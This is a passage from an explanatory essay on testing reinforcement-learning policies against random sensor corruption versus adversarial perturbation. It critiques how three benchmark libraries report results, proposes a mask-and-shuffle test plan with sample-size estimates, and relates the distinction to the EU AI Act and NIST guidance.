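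The first item should make clear when the disturbance occurs. Gu and colleagues use "post-training" for a disturbance that affects a policy only during testing. But in one experiment they labeled post-training, they added noise to the rewards during training and tested the finished policies without any disturbance. The resulting return is useful for judging the training method, but it doesn't show how a policy performs when a disturbance occurs during testing.

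An evaluation should also state what its budget limits. Mohan and colleagues use the same budgets, up to 0.05, for all their policies. For policies that choose from a list of actions, the budget limits the change to each reading. For policies with continuous actions, such as a steering angle, it limits the Euclidean length of the whole change. Their driving task has 25 readings, so a budget of 0.05 per reading allows a change of length 0.25, five times the limit for a continuous policy. In that task, a continuous policy kept all of its return under attack, while one with a list of actions lost up to 3 per cent. Because the limits differed, this doesn't show that the continuous policy was more robust.

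An evaluation should assume that the attacker knows about any defence that processes observations before they reach the policy. In RoAd-RL, the attack program receives the observation and the policy, and the defence then processes the altered observation. The best defence averages the latest three observations. On a spacecraft-landing task, it raised one policy's score under PGD from 0.59 to 0.75, where 1 is the score without an attack. An attacker who knew about the averaging could hold a false reading steady for three steps so that the average would not remove it.

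### What three benchmark libraries report

| Library | How it separates the two tests | What it reports | What a comparison would still need |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robust Gymnasium (Gu and colleagues) | Separate random and adversarial modes, with some captions that mix them | Returns, mostly from three to five training runs | Consistent labels and the attacker's search effort |
| RoAd-RL (Mohan and colleagues) | One "attack" category that can also hold random noise | One score per attack, averaged over budgets | A random test at the same budgets |
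| RobustRLlib (Chen and colleagues) | A "mode" entry for every disturbance | Returns averaged over groups of disturbances | Equal budgets, search effort and separate averages |

RobustRLlib describes disturbances the most completely. For each one, it records the part of the system affected, the quantity changed, the mode, the size, how often the program draws a new value, an optional schedule, and the seed of the random number generator. This is nearly everything another tester would need to repeat a random test, but repeating an attack requires more information. Two PGD attacks with the same limit would have identical entries even if one took ten steps and the other a thousand.

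The averages are less informative than these descriptions. Chen and colleagues' broadest comparison covers 20 training methods and 220 disturbances, none of which changes an observation. Most alter physical properties such as gravity, friction or motor strength, and eight are adversarial changes to actions. A high overall score therefore doesn't measure how well a method handles random masks or false sensor readings. A separate set of 44 disturbances includes the tests of false observations.

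The broad comparison also sorts disturbances into four levels of severity. This is reasonable for gravity, where a change of 40 per cent is more severe than one of 10 per cent. The adversarial action changes have no natural order of severity, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge. The attack that opposes the policy's chosen action is in the mildest level for one maze task and the most severe for another. An average over a level therefore combines a measured distance from normal conditions with a more or less arbitrary ranking of attacks.

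RoAd-RL has a different averaging problem. For each policy, Mohan and colleagues measure the return at budgets of 0, 0.005, 0.01, 0.025 and 0.05, plot it against the budget, and divide the area under the curve by the area for the same policy without an attack. Suppose a policy keeps its full return up to a budget of 0.025 and loses everything at 0.05. With straight lines between the measured points, its score is

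$$\frac{0.025 \times 1 + 0.025 \times \tfrac{1}{2}}{0.05} = 0.75.$$

A policy that keeps three-quarters of its return at every budget above zero scores 0.76, and a policy with a different pattern of losses can get the same score. An operator would want to know which of the two will control the cart, but can't tell from the score. The library can also calculate the average of a policy's worst episodes, but the published results contain only the area score.

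Dividing by the clean return can give misleading scores when that return is low. In the landing task, attacks appeared to improve one poorly trained policy, which scored 1.28 to 1.47. Mohan and colleagues warn that this is not robustness. In the driving task, another policy scored exactly 1.000 under every combination of attack and defence. A policy that ignored its observations would produce the same result, so a tester should check whether the policy's actions ever change.

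When a policy is tested against several attacks, the relevant figure is its return under the most damaging one. In the landing task, one policy scored 0.85 under PGD and 0.79 under the simpler FGSM, so averaging the two would overstate its robustness.

None of the three papers describes a built-in random mask or shuffle of observations. A tester could add both to RoAd-RL fairly easily, because its attacks are functions that take an observation and return an altered one, but the library would then label a random mask as an attack. A better design would use a neutral name for all such functions, require testers to record how they select each disturbance, and prevent them from averaging results across different selection methods.

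Another part of Chen and colleagues' study, in which a robot arm opens a drawer, shows the value of reporting results separately. Two training methods both scored 99.6 per cent on opening the drawer, but 84 per cent of episodes stayed within a limit on joint strain with one method and none did with the other. The score for opening the drawer alone would not have shown this difference.

### What a mask-and-shuffle test allows a tester to claim

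The cooking agent PIP shows how the wording of a claim can go further than the test. The random results at a corruption rate of 0.2 support this statement:

In the Open kitchen, with 12 held-out partners, PIP averaged 249.0 points on clean observations. It averaged 207.1 when each observation had an independent 20 per cent chance of going blank, and 187.8 when each channel had an independent 20 per cent chance of being randomly shuffled.

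They don't support this one:

> PIP keeps 83 per cent of its return when it loses a fifth of its observations.

The second statement leaves out the first's condition that the losses were independent. It would therefore also cover a blackout that lasts a fifth of the episode, or an attacker who blanks the screen whenever the partner approaches with a hot pan, and the random test measured neither. "PIP is adversarially robust to masks and shuffles" is an even stronger claim.

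To test the broader claims, a tester would first fix the budget at exactly 480 blackouts in every 2,400-step episode, which is the average number at a rate of 0.2. The tests would then be:

1. Place the 480 blackouts at random steps. This is the baseline.
2. Put all 480 in one block that starts at a random step. This is still random corruption, and it shows how PIP copes with a long outage.
3. Draw 100 schedules of 480 blackouts, find the one that lowers PIP's return most, and measure that schedule again on fresh episodes. This is a weak attack.
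4. Train an adversary to decide at each step whether to use a blackout.

If the learned adversary does less harm than the random block, the tester should report the return under the random block as the tighter upper bound on the worst-case return. The threat model determines whether the adversary may train with the same 12 partners used in the final test. If the attacker wouldn't know whom PIP will work with, the adversary should train with other partners.

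Shuffles need a budget measured in channels. If the observation has ten channels, a rate of 0.2 affects two of them per step on average, so the baseline would shuffle exactly two random channels at every step. In a weaker attack, the adversary would choose the two channels and shuffle their values at random. In a stronger attack, it would also choose the new arrangement. Comparing these attacks would show how much of the damage comes from hiding the right information and how much from replacing it with false information.

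These comparisons need more episodes than the original test. If PIP's standard error of 12.2 came from 120 independent episodes, its returns have a standard deviation of about 134. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of 20 points at the usual 5 per cent significance level, the tester would need

$$n \approx \frac{2 \times 134^2 \times (1.96 + 0.84)^2}{20^2} \approx 700$$

episodes for each condition, or more if episodes with the same partner resemble each other. Using the same partners and starting positions in every condition would help to lower the number.

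### Two tables for the results

The results of random and adversarial tests should go in separate tables. The first would contain the averages under each distribution. For PIP, it can already be filled in:

| Random corruption | Distribution | Mean return | Share of clean return |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Clean observations | 249.0 | 100% |
| Blackout | Whole observation, probability 0.2 at each step | 207.1 | 83% |
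| Channel shuffle | Each channel, probability 0.2 at each step | 187.8 | 75% |

A full version would add the number of episodes, a confidence interval for each mean, and, if the tester has defined failure, the number of failures.

The second table would contain the worst results that the tester could find, next to a random result with the same budget:

| Optimised perturbation | Budget | Search | Random result at this budget | Lowest mean return found | Certified minimum |
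|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Timed blackouts | 480 steps per episode | Best of 100 schedules, then learned adversaries | Not tested | Not tested | None |
| Chosen channels, random rearrangement | Two channels per step | Learned adversaries | Not tested | Not tested | None |
| Chosen channels and rearrangement | Two channels per step | Learned adversaries | Not tested | Not tested | None |

The blank entries keep readers from mistaking the first table for a complete assessment. Once the last two columns are both filled in, the true worst case lies between their values, apart from sampling error.

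The tester should not combine the tables into an overall robustness score. An operator worried about loose cables would weigh the two results very differently from one worried about sabotage. The choice of test can also change which policy ranks higher, as it did for the HalfCheetah policies.

### Faults and attacks in law and standards

Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act makes a similar distinction for "high-risk" AI systems, which include some safety components of machines. It treats faults as a matter of robustness and attacks as a matter of cybersecurity. Paragraph 4 requires these systems to be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies in the system or its surroundings, and mentions backup systems as one way to achieve this. Paragraph 5 requires resilience against unauthorised people who exploit a system's weaknesses, for example through inputs designed to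 make a model err.

A random mask-and-shuffle test is mainly evidence about faults, and an adversarial test is mainly evidence about attacks. The match isn't exact, because the Act classifies disturbances by their cause, while the tests differ in how the tester selects them. For example, a random test can measure the expected damage from an attacker who jams the cart's radio at random times. A tester may also need a search to discover how dangerous a fault is, such as a cut cable that disables all five front sensors at once. A careful manufacturer would therefore use both kinds of test for both paragraphs.

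Article 15 of the EU AI Act doesn't prescribe a particular test or a passing score. Article 13 requires the instructions for a high-risk system to state the levels of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity that the provider has tested. Separate tables for random corruption and adversarial perturbation would make it easier to see which results support each level.

These duties don't apply yet. An amending law that entered into force on 27 July 2026 postponed them, as *The National Law Review* reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). They will apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses that the Act lists, such as recruitment and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products already covered by EU safety law, such as machinery.

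The US National Institute of Standards and Technology published *Adversarial Machine Learning* (NIST AI 100-2, 2025) as voluntary guidance. It provides a common vocabulary for deliberate attacks and classifies them by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge, among other things. A false reading that an attacker feeds to a finished policy would be an "evasion" attack. These categories would help a tester describe the attacker in a report, but the tester would still have to state the experiment's budget and search effort. Random sensor faults fall outside the document's main subject, so a tester who follows it alone would have no reason to run the mask-and-shuffle test.
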